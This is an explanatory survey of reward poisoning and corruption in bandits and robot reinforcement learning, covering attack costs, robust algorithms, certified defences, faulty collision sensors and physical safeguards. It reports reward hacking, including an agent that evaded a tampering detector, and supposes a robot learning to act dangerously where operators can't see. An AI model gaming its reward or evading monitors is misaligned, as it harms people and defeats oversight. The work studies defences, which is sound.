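Suppose a robot chooses between two grips that earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and an intruder wants it to use the worse one. If the intruder takes only 0.1 off the reward for the better grip, that grip still earns 0.9 and the robot still prefers it. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) proves that a fixed reduction smaller than the gap between the two rewards, here 0.2, fails. With a larger reduction, the total amount the intruder subtracts over T trials grows only in proportion to log T, because the robot rarely tries a grip that appears worse. Going from 10,000 trials to a million raises that total by about half, while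 the reward the robot loses grows from about 2,000 to about 200,000.

An intruder can change the rewards even less and still mislead one standard learner, which picks the action with the highest plausible reward. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) shows that the total change needed over T rounds can grow as slowly as √log T, and that no intruder can do much better. If the grips' rewards were closer together, each change could be smaller, but the robot would also lose less by choosing the wrong grip.

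Learners that abandon actions early can be misled with especially little corruption. One common method tries all actions in turn and calculates a range of plausible average rewards for each. When one action's whole range lies below another's, the method permanently drops the action with the lower range. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) point out in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that corrupting a number of early trials proportional to log T is enough to make this method drop the best action. The robot will then lose 0.2 on every remaining trial, even if the intruder leaves.

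A learner can protect itself by never dropping an action completely. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, divide training into stages, each up to several times as long as the one before. The number of trials an action gets in a stage is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(\text{estimated gap in the previous stage})^2}$$

An action that seems 0.2 worse than the best gets 25 units of trials, and one that seems 0.5 worse gets 4. If early corruption makes the better grip look 0.5 worse, the robot still tries it often enough to discover the mistake. Each stage uses only the previous stage's results, so old corruption gradually loses its effect.

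### Learners with different tolerance

The 2018 bandit paper had proposed another protection, running several learners in parallel and giving some of them only a small random sample of the data. If the total corruption is 50, a learner that receives one trial in 64 can expect less than one unit of it. The corruption therefore barely affects that learner's conclusions, but it needs 64 times as many trials to reach them. The learners that receive more data make most of the early decisions, and the slower ones overrule them by eliminating bad actions.

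Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, extended this idea from single choices to tasks with many steps. Their budget counts corrupted episodes, in which the intruder may change both the rewards and the effects of the robot's actions. Learner number ℓ uses roughly one episode in 2^ℓ for its own estimates, and the algorithm works as follows:

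1. The most tolerant learner calculates upper and lower limits on the value of each action in each state.
2. It removes every action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit, and passes the remaining actions to the next learner.
3. Each less tolerant learner chooses only among the actions it receives, shortens the list further and passes it on.
4. The robot starts each episode with the least tolerant learner in control. At every step there is a small chance that a more tolerant one takes over.

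With 50 corrupted episodes, learner 6 is the first whose sample contains fewer than one of them on average. It corrects the mistakes of learners 1 to 5. The algorithm doesn't need the number of corrupted episodes as an input, because it runs learners for every level of corruption up to the length of training.

If a misled learner always moves the arm to the upper drawer, a more tolerant learner that never goes there can't judge what the robot should do next. Bandits don't have this problem. The handover in the last step solves it by occasionally letting the more tolerant learner take control partway through an episode, so that it collects data from the states the misled learner visits.

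The learners also have to favour promising actions instead of trying all the remaining ones equally often. In a task with 20 steps and two possible actions at each, a robot choosing evenly would follow any particular sequence about once in a million episodes.

### How the loss grows with the budget

Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, Lykouris and colleagues prove that the regret is at most about C√T + C². The corruption multiplies the ordinary cost of learning, √T. Chen, Du and Jamieson replaced this with √T + C², and Wei and colleagues reached √T + C. The table compares these formulas for 10,000 attempts, each with a return between 0 and 1:

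| Corruption C | Lykouris and colleagues, (1 + C)√T + C² | Chen, Du and Jamieson, √T + C² | Wei and colleagues, √T + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 200 | 110 |
| 50 | 7,600 | 2,600 | 150 |
| 200 | 60,100 | 40,100 | 300 |

The robot can't lose more than 10,000, so the first two formulas guarantee nothing when the corruption is 200. The numbers show only how the bounds grow, because the omitted factors can be large and the papers measure C differently.

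If the intruder can change only rewards, the algorithm of Chen, Du and Jamieson for intruders who act before seeing the robot's choice already achieves √T + C. The C² term comes from tampering with the effects of actions. However, their algorithm treats each policy as a separate option, which is impractical except in very small problems. Wei and colleagues achieved √T + C with an efficient algorithm, even when the intruder tampers with both rewards and the effects of actions. They also run several learners, each of which assumes a different total corruption. A learner that assumes more corruption is safer but loses more reward through caution, and one that assumes too little may fail. The algorithm chooses among them during training.

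No method can remove the last C. Gupta and colleagues prove this by imagining an intruder who swaps the rewards of two actions in a random half of the trials. With the two grips, each swap changes the rewards by 0.2, so the intruder uses an average of 0.1 per trial, and a budget of 50 lasts for about 500 trials. During those trials, both grips appear to earn an average of 0.9, and the robot can't tell from anything it observes which is better, as in the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues. If it chooses at random, it loses 0.1 per trial, or 50 in total. If it always uses the same grip, it loses nothing when that grip is the better one and 100 when it is the worse one. The robot therefore can't guarantee a loss below 50, even if it knows the budget in advance.

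Some algorithms for bandit problems seem to escape this limit, with a regret of about √T however large the corruption, but only because their regret is measured with the corrupted rewards. Gupta and colleagues explain that in this example such an algorithm loses reward on the clean trials and makes up for it on the corrupted ones, so its measured regret can be low even if the drawer stays shut.

The unavoidable loss can also be several times the corruption budget C. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies intruders who see the robot's action before they alter its reward, in problems where the reward is a weighted sum of d features. The unavoidable loss due to corruption is then of the order of d × C, so with ten features, 50 units of corruption could reduce the total reward by about 500 units. The paper's algorithm matches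 this limit up to logarithmic factors, but it must be given the budget.

### Problems that resist poisoning

The cost of misleading a robot also depends on the problem it is solving. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, work out which problems an intruder can poison cheaply. They study *linear* Markov decision processes, where d features describe each action in each state and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

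$$r(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(s,a)$$

The probabilities of the next states are linear in the same features. The intruder has a target policy in mind, and the question is whether some other set of weights θ would

- leave the reward for the target policy's own actions unchanged,
- make each of those actions better than every alternative by a margin m, in all the states that the target policy visits, and
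- stay within a fixed size limit.

If the largest possible m is positive, an attacker can make the robot follow the target policy in nearly all episodes with total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise, the corruption needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to the length of training. A standard optimisation program can calculate m when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

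The two grips show how a problem can resist poisoning. Suppose the reward is a single feature multiplied by a weight of 1, and the feature is 1.0 for the better grip and 0.8 for the worse one. If an intruder leaves the worse grip's reward at 0.8, the weight must stay at 1 and the better grip's reward at 1.0. The margin is −0.2, so this problem is resistant. If the intruder reports a reward of 0.5 for the better grip, a robot that fits one weight lowers its estimates for both grips and still prefers the better one. To reverse the order, the intruder would also have to keep altering the worse grip's rewards. If each grip has its own weight, the intruder can make one look worse without affecting the other, so the problem is easy to poison.

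This resistance depends on how the robot learns. The proof shows that a resistant problem protects one standard algorithm, which uses the linear features. A robot that kept a separate average for each grip would get no protection from the single weight. The test also covers only one target policy, or a set of closely related ones, at a time, so an intruder who would accept any bad behaviour can look for a target that works.

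Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their prediction on three simulated tasks. The intruder's targets were to make the half-cheetah run backwards, the car in MountainCar climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum stay horizontal instead of upright. These tasks aren't linear, so a program first learned linear features for each. The features varied between runs, and the same task could come out as poisonable in one run and resistant in another. For each task, the researchers collected 100 versions of each type and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the prediction was correct by two measures, the growth of the intruder's cost and the behaviour the robot learned:

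| Task | Predicted poisonable: cost levelled off | Predicted poisonable: robot learned the target | Predicted resistant: cost kept growing | Predicted resistant: robot did not learn the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Predictions of resistance were wrong in 7% to 12% of cases, judged by what the robot learned. For a designer, this mistake is more dangerous than wrongly predicting vulnerability. The researchers note that the guarantee covers the learned linear version of a task and may not hold for the original. The same physical task can be judged both resistant and vulnerable, so a prediction of resistance is weak evidence about the robot itself.

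### A guaranteed return from stored data

When a robot learns from a log, designers can limit how much any one record affects the resulting policy. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) does this with differential privacy, a technique that normally prevents a trained model from revealing personal data. At each update, the program caps the influence of every record and then adds random noise, so an altered record can change the update only slightly, and the noise makes that change hard to distinguish from chance.

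The training is random, so the same log can produce many different policies. Differential privacy guarantees that changing up to r records has only a limited effect on the probability of any result. If a result had probability p with the clean log, its probability with the altered log is at least

$$e^{-\varepsilon}(p - \delta)$$

where ε and δ depend on the noise and on r. This applies to the probability that the return exceeds 10, 20 or any other level. Adding up these probabilities over all levels gives the average return, so if returns lie between 0 and b,

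$$J_{\text{poisoned}} \;\ge\; e^{-\varepsilon}\,(J_{\text{clean}} - b\,\delta)$$

Suppose the average return is 87 with clean data, b is 100 and δ is 0.001. The guaranteed return is 52.7 if ε is 0.5 and 32.0 if ε is 1. More noise lowers ε but makes the policy worse. In the simulated half-cheetah task, the average return with clean data was 96.5 without noise and 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at three increasing noise levels. One algorithm's score on the Atari game Breakout fell from 389 to 103 at the highest noise level.

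The researchers count altered records in two ways. An intruder who interferes during data collection can change whole *trajectories*, the complete records of single attempts. An intruder who reaches the log later changes individual steps, or *transitions*. For the same guaranteed return, the method tolerates about ten times as many altered transitions as altered trajectories. But each trajectory has about 1,000 transitions, so the trajectory guarantee covers far more altered data.

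To see how the guarantee compares with actual tampering, Liu and colleagues altered the rewards in 10% or 20% of the 2,000 half-cheetah trajectories. They either replaced them with random numbers between −1 and 1 or reversed their signs. They used the middle noise level and tested each case in 150 runs:

| Altered rewards | Share of trajectories | Average return | Lowest return in 150 runs | Guaranteed average |
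|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 79.7 | 76.5 | 48.8 |
| Random | 20% | 75.9 | 72.0 | 23.2 |
| Reversed | 10% | 68.5 | 61.3 | 48.8 |
| Reversed | 20% | 61.0 | 56.4 | 23.2 |

With 10% of trajectories altered at random, the robot earned 31 points more than the guarantee. The guarantee is lower because it covers any change to those trajectories, including changes to the recorded states and actions by an intruder who knows everything about the task, while the tests tried two simple changes. If the altered trajectories were a random sample, both changes would only shrink the average rewards, as in Romoff and colleagues' replacement test, and the best policy would stay the same. A better-informed intruder could do more damage, but the 31-point gap doesn't show how much more, because the guarantee may be lower than the worst return an intruder could cause. A designer who needs a return of at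 least 60 can't rely on this guarantee, even though every run in the 10% tests reached that return.

The researchers didn't report how a policy trained without noise performed on the same altered data, so the table doesn't show how much the defence helped. The calculation also starts from a clean log. Designers can use it to find out how much harm later tampering might do, but someone who has only a poisoned log can't use it to find out what clean data would have produced.

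A second guarantee covers individual decisions. The program trains 50 policies with different random noise and chooses the action that most of them select. If the majority is large enough, no permitted change to the log can reverse it. In the Atari game Freeway, with 976 trajectories, the chosen action withstood changes to an average of 59 trajectories at the middle noise level, compared with 10 for the earlier method *COPA*. The researchers tested this guarantee only on games with a short list of possible actions, whereas a robot arm chooses from a continuous range of movements.

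### How realistic is the threat to robots?

Liu and colleagues write that industrial users widely regard poisoning as the most pressing security risk to reinforcement learning, citing a 2020 article on industry attitudes. This is evidence that users are concerned about poisoning, but not that attacks have occurred. Like Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, they ran their experiments in simulation, and neither group cites a real attack on a robot.

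The 2018 bandit paper by Lykouris and colleagues gives the examples of fraudulent clicks on advertisements and fake restaurant reviews, where any member of the public can supply false feedback. A robot's reward usually comes from its own sensors, which are harder for outsiders to reach. An intruder who can change those readings during training may also be able to send commands to the motors, and would then have little reason to corrupt the reward.

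Poisoning is more plausible when training data comes from someone else. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the example of training in an untrusted simulator, and Liu and colleagues point to datasets collected by unknown parties. In both cases, an outsider could influence a robot's behaviour without access to the robot.

The guarantees apply equally to accidental and deliberate corruption. If a loose cable corrupts the rewards in 50 attempts before an engineer notices, those attempts use up as much of the corruption budget as 50 that an intruder altered.

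## From robust learning to safe operation

A trained policy usually no longer uses the reward. It turns camera images and joint angles into movements, so engineers could disconnect the success detector without changing what the robot does. But the reward shaped the policy during training, so errors in the reward persist in the robot's behaviour. If a robot learned to cut corners because its collision sensor was faulty, it will keep cutting them after engineers replace the sensor, until they retrain the robot.

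A robot that keeps learning in use can gradually lose its good behaviour if a sensor fails, for example if the cable to its collision sensor works loose in the third month. A fixed policy that learned with a working sensor would behave as before. However, the learning robot can recover once someone repairs the cable, which a fixed policy trained on bad data can't do.

### A sensor that misses collisions

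Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route past a blind corner or a slow route around it. The fast route earns 10 but has a 5% chance of a collision that costs 100. The slow route earns 6 and never leads to a collision. The robot's sensor misses 60% of collisions, so it records one in only 2% of fast runs:

| | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 6 |
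| Observed average reward | 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8 | 6 |

The robot learns to take the fast route. More training reinforces this choice, because the observed average rewards settle at 8 for the fast route and 6 for the slow one. If the miss rate had been below 20%, the fast route's observed average would have been below 6, and the same algorithm would have learned the slow route.

The regret is only 1 per run, but 1,000 runs include about 50 collisions, of which about 20 appear in the log. A bound on regret, or a certified minimum return, limits the total reward lost but doesn't determine how much of that loss comes from injuries. Designers have to choose the size of the collision penalty, which determines how injuries trade off against other losses of reward.

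If the engineers know the miss rate, they can divide the recorded collision rate by 0.4 to recover the true 5%, as in the correction for known error rates. This works only if the sensor misses the same share of collisions on every route.

### A separate limit on collisions

Designers can avoid choosing a penalty by keeping collisions out of the reward and setting a limit on them. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the robot receives a reward and a separate number called the *cost* at each step. It looks for the policy that solves

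$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where J_R is the average return, J_C is the average total cost and d is the limit. With a cost of 1 per collision, a limit of 3% means d = 0.03.

Many methods turn the limit into a price λ on each unit of cost and maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The penalty per collision rises when the recorded collision rate is above the limit and falls, but never below zero, when the rate is under it. With a perfect sensor, the penalty in this example would rise to 80, where the fast route's expected penalty, 0.05 × 80 = 4, cancels its advantage of 4. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route in 60% of runs and has a collision in exactly 3% of all runs, because the limit applies to the average over runs rather than to each run.

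With the faulty sensor, the robot records collisions in 2% of runs. This is below the limit, so the collision penalty stays at zero and the robot always takes the fast route. It appears to comply but collides in 5% of runs. In general, a limit of d on the recorded collision rate permits a true rate of up to d/(1 − miss rate), which is 7.5% here. Separate constraints therefore need trustworthy measurements as much as rewards do.

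An independent check can reveal the problem. If people watch 100 runs and see no collisions, they can be about 95% confident that the true collision rate is below 3%. A robot that collides in 5% of runs would pass that check less than 1% of the time.

### When the learner underestimates its costs

Even with a perfect sensor, the learner's own estimates of future cost tend to be too low. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace this to the same mechanism that makes Q-learning overestimate rewards. When a policy exceeds its limit, the algorithm steers it toward the actions with the lowest estimated cost, and an estimate is often the lowest because its error happened to be negative:

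$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a (Q_C(s,a) + \varepsilon_a)\big] \;\le\; \min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

Here Q_C is the true future cost of an action and ε is an error that averages to zero. Because the robot underestimates the cost, it mistakes dangerous states for safe ones and explores them. The researchers compared the estimates from two standard algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 attempts and found that the algorithms consistently underestimated the cost during training.

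Their remedy, MICE, adds an extra cost near places where the robot has already got into trouble:

1. The program stores the states in which the latest policy incurred a cost.
2. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and gives each a similarity of 0.001/(l² + 0.001), where l is the distance. The similarity is 1 at a distance of zero and only 0.09 at a distance of 0.1.
3. It adds the similarities, takes the square root, scales the result and adds it to the recorded cost.
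4. It compares its cost estimates with the costs of recent attempts, and reduces the extra cost if the estimates are too high.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks with six random seeds each. It exceeded the cost limit much less than the other methods while earning similar or higher returns. In the four tasks that rewarded running but limited speed, it stayed within the limit throughout training. A cruder version that added a fixed amount to every estimate earned lower returns, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Gao and colleagues prove a bound on how far an updated policy can exceed the limit, but it contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the bound can be far above the limit itself.

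The researchers acknowledge that the simulator in these experiments supplied every cost without error. On the delivery robot, the collisions that the sensor recorded would add the blind corner to memory, and the extra cost might discourage the fast route for a while. But step 4 corrects the estimates toward the recorded costs, so the estimated collision rate would eventually settle near 2%. For noisy costs, the researchers suggest storing states by their expected future cost, which reduces the influence of single outliers but can't restore collisions that the sensor never recorded.

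Gu and colleagues tested noisy costs on a simulated walker. They added Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to each cost the learner observed. The CRPO algorithm deteriorated quickly, while PCRPO did better with noise than without. This noise leaves the average recorded cost correct, so the results don't show how either algorithm would cope with missed collisions.

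Accurate costs don't guarantee compliance either. In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano under limits on joint movement or motor power. Two algorithms reduced the cost under both kinds of limit. They played no worse than unconstrained PPO with limits on joint movement, but worse with limits on power. In one test with four hands, the researchers varied the permitted cost per piece from 4.32 to 144, and both algorithms tested still exceeded the strictest limit after 5 million training steps.

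### Training against a set of possible rewards

Designers who don't know how wrong a reward is can list the rewards they consider possible and train for the worst of them. This is *max-min* training:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{U}} \; J(\pi, r)$$

where 𝒰 is the *uncertainty set*, the collection of possible reward functions. Suppose the delivery robot's designers know only that the sensor misses between 0% and 60% of collisions. The 2% that it records could then mean a true rate anywhere from 2% to 5%, and the fast route is worth between 5 and 8. Its worst value is below the slow route's 6, so the robot takes the slow route.

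If the sensor is perfect, the fast route was worth 8 and the robot gives up 2 per run by being cautious. The result also depends heavily on the set of sensor errors the designers allow for. If they assume at most 40% misses, the fast route's worst value is 6.7 and the robot takes it. If they allow for unrecorded collisions in a further 12% of runs on either route, the worst values fall to −4 and −6, and the robot will stand still if that earns 0.

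Max-min training is also hard to carry out. It usually involves an adversary, a second optimisation process that searches the set for the reward that hurts the current policy most. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that many rewards in such a set differ only in ways that cannot affect behaviour. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add

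$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole attempt, each state's number enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

In the paper's smallest example, a robot chooses between two actions that lead to the same next state. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.5 are equivalent to 0.4 and 0.7, because only the difference of 0.3 matters. An adversary that works from noisy estimates can waste steps moving between equivalent pairs. The new method keeps one representative of each group of equivalent rewards, and the researchers prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged. In a small gridworld, the adversary's steps became more useful and the final policy had a substantially higher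 worst-case return.

For larger tasks, the method avoids the adversary altogether. Earlier work had shown that two common additions to the training objective amount to max-min training over particular sets. One is a bonus for keeping the policy's actions random (the *entropy* bonus), and the other is the KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. The researchers therefore train a network to represent Φ, subtract the part of the reward that doesn't affect behaviour, and run PPO with either addition. The table gives average returns over five seeds, measured with the original reward:

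| Task | Entropy bonus | Entropy bonus, new method | KL penalty | KL penalty, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 | 3,215 | 2,882 | 3,249 |
| Walker | 2,862 | 3,386 | 2,677 | 3,577 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,387 | 1,626 | 1,583 | 3,288 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 506 | 373 | 418 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 4,240 | 5,085 | 4,434 | 6,087 |

In theory, subtracting this part of the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the gains come from easier learning rather than greater caution. These comparisons only include robust methods, so they don't measure how much performance is lost by being cautious relative to ordinary training.

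Liu and colleagues also altered the training rewards so that the walker could be rewarded for moving backwards. When the alteration was large, the walker's return under the original reward was −188 with the new method and −260 without it. Both policies failed at the task, where returns above 3,000 are possible.

The entropy bonus wouldn't solve the collision problem. With observed rewards of 8 and 6 and a weight of 2, the robot takes the fast route in 73% of runs and still has collisions in 3.7% of all runs. Even a very large bonus only brings the split close to half and half, because its set of possible rewards treats errors on both routes alike. The designers' set led to the slow route because it reflected the fact that the sensor errs by missing collisions.

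### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach lets the robot trust a reward less where the evidence about it conflicts. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures two kinds of disagreement. The program keeps five separate estimates of each action's value, and several annotators score the reward. The robot then prefers the action with the highest

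$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda\,(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

where μ is the average value estimate, σ_m is the spread of the five estimates and σ_h is the spread of the annotators' scores. The constants λ, α and β set how strongly disagreement counts. With λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action with a value of 8 and spreads of 1 and 3 gets a score of 8/5 = 1.6. An action with a value of 6 and no disagreement keeps its score of 6.

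The main tests used gridworlds with trap squares that had a high observed reward but a bad true one. On the largest grid, with three traps, a standard deep Q-network made about 4,290 trap visits in the last 100 episodes. The new method made 274, or 94% fewer. In a comparison of versions, trap visits fell from 16 to 4 when the robot used only the spread of its own estimates, to 9 when it used only the annotators' spread, and to about 0 when it used both.

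Singha simulated the annotators and designed them to disagree at the traps. One gave scores close to the truth, one rated the traps as moderately appealing, and one gave them wildly varying scores. Disagreement marked exactly the places where the reward was wrong. The method assumes that disagreement generally does this, but with the faulty collision sensor it does not. The sensor misses 60% of collisions wherever the robot learns, so after enough runs all five estimates for the fast route are about 8. The annotators also agree if they see only the sensor's log.

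The reported results also conflict in places. A second table for the three-trap grid gives 141 and 10 trap visits. Singha reports that the gap between observed and true returns fell to 3.2, but the method's listed returns, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. The paper treats returns of about 350 on a simulated walker as a sign that PPO was exploiting the simulator, because a smoothly moving reference policy earned about 110. But ordinary PPO earned more than 2,000 on a simulated walker in Romoff's and Chen's experiments, so a return of 350 is weak evidence of exploitation.

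The formula has a more serious problem when values are negative, as they are for actions likely to end in a collision. Greater uncertainty increases the divisor, which brings a negative score closer to zero and so raises it. An action with an estimated value of −100 and a divisor of 10 gets a score of −10, which beats a reliably estimated −20. The robot then prefers the worse action because its value is uncertain. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score covers only positive values. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement would keep the actions in the right order, though the paper rejects this method as less stable.

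### What robustness tests measure

Most papers test their methods on a few tasks with disturbances of their own choosing, which makes results hard to compare. Robust-Gymnasium, the benchmark from Gu and colleagues, offers more than sixty simulated tasks and can disturb the observed state, the reward, the action or the physics of the environment. OmniPiano has 912 settings of a single kind of task, in which one to five robot hands play a piece from a digital score. The table compares their published reward tests:

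| | Robust-Gymnasium | OmniPiano |
|---|---|---|
| Main task for the reward test | Half-cheetah | Two hands playing *Clair de Lune* |
| Disturbance at each step | Gaussian noise with a mean of zero | Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a constant shift |
| Size | Standard deviation of 0.1 and one higher level | 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 |
| Main finding | PPO trained with noise sometimes did better in noise-free tests | Disturbed actions and hand positions did the most harm to PPO |

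The description of the Robust-Gymnasium test gives both 0.5 and 0.15 as the higher noise level. Both benchmarks present their reward results mainly as learning curves, without exact scores. In OmniPiano, soft actor-critic and a robust variant of it played better than PPO under Gaussian reward noise, while EPPO did worst. On a piece for three hands, PPO's performance fell as the researchers combined more disturbances.

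None of these reward disturbances changes which policy is best, provided every attempt lasts equally long. The tests therefore measure how well an algorithm learns from a noisy signal that still ranks the best policy first. On the delivery robot, an algorithm that copes well with such noise would learn to take the slow route if the collision sensor worked, but would choose the fast route if the sensor missed 60% of collisions.

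Robust-Gymnasium also distinguishes disturbances during training from disturbances that begin afterwards. Both kinds are informative for observations and actions. A disturbance to rewards can affect behaviour only if it occurs during training, because a policy that no longer learns will act the same whatever happens to its reward.

A learning program's performance can get worse while its reward stays about the same. In an OmniPiano experiment, Xu and colleagues added noise to the observations of a group of learning programs that controlled four hands together. The reward barely changed, but the F1 score, which combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that were pressed, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. This can happen because the reward also counts how close the fingertips are to the keys and how much energy the hands use.

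The most important omission is errors that the policy learns to exploit. Random noise affects all behaviours equally, whereas if a reward model mistakenly rewards opening the wrong drawer, the robot gets more reward by opening that drawer more often. Methods such as quantilisation were designed to address errors like this, which are absent from tests with random noise. Robust-Gymnasium lets an adversary choose the disturbance, but its published test, which used a language model as the adversary, disturbed the observed state rather than the reward.

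A better test would give a fixed false reward to one reachable behaviour, or delete some of the recorded collisions, and measure true reward and collisions separately. The gridworld with a corrupt tile and the cabinet with a decoy drawer are tests of this kind. Neither benchmark reports such a test for rewards, and both benchmarks run entirely in simulation.

### Protections that do not use the reward

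Because robust training can fail without any sign in the reward, engineers also limit what the finished robot can do. These limits act between the policy and the motors, or on the motors directly, and work the same way whatever the policy has learned.

The simplest safeguards are limits on speed and force. The motor controller applies them to whatever movement the policy outputs. An arm's kinetic energy is ½mv², so an arm with a moving mass of 10 kg carries 5 joules at 1 metre per second and 1.25 joules at half that speed. A cap on motor torque limits how hard the arm can push once it touches something.

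A *runtime filter*, sometimes called a shield, checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces those that could lead to harm. For example, it may require that the robot can always stop before it reaches a person. If the system takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate of a, a robot moving at speed v needs a distance of

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.2 metres to stop. If a person is standing 0.15 metres away, the filter cuts the speed to at most 0.82 metres per second, regardless of how the policy ranks the fast route.

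The filter does require the person's location. Suppose it misses 10% of impending collisions, independently of everything else, and prevents the rest. The collision rate on the fast route would fall from 5% to 0.5%. If the filter instead relied on sensors that failed in the same 60% of cases as the collision sensor, the rate would fall only to 3%. A filter that shares the reward's sensors can therefore fail in the same situations where training went wrong.

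An emergency stop cuts power to the motors or brakes them when a person presses a button or a separate circuit detects a fault. It needs no model of the task, but a person using the button has to react in time. If they take half a second to press it, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre in that time.

Stopping a robot that is still learning can also affect what it learns. When a stop ends an attempt before the reward arrives, training favours behaviour that avoids stops. The robot may learn to move more safely, or to do the dangerous part where the operator can't see it. Engineers can avoid this by leaving interrupted attempts out of the training data, but then the robot learns nothing from them.

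Each protection leaves some kinds of harm untouched:

| Protection | What it limits | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | The energy and pressure of contact | A gentle push that tips over a hot pan, or slow contact with a sharp tool |
| Runtime filter | Actions that its model predicts will be unsafe | Hazards missing from the model, and people its sensors don't detect |
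| Emergency stop | How long a dangerous movement continues | Harm that happens before anyone reacts, or that comes from stopping, such as a walking robot falling over |
| All three | Physically dangerous movement | Careful handling of the wrong object |

More generally, Singha points out that a robot can satisfy all its safety constraints and still exploit a faulty reward. After training with Robometer, the physical arm in *CriticHack* opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials. Pulling that drawer takes about the same speed and force as pulling the right one, so none of these protections would stop the arm. If the drawers held medicines, the mistake could harm a patient.

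To catch errors in the goal, engineers need a check such as a scanner that reads the drawer's label before the robot pulls the handle. The scanner can make mistakes too. If engineers also use its output as a reward, training may produce a policy that fools the scanner, just as Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to evade a tampering detector. Keeping the scanner's output out of training removes the incentive to fool it.
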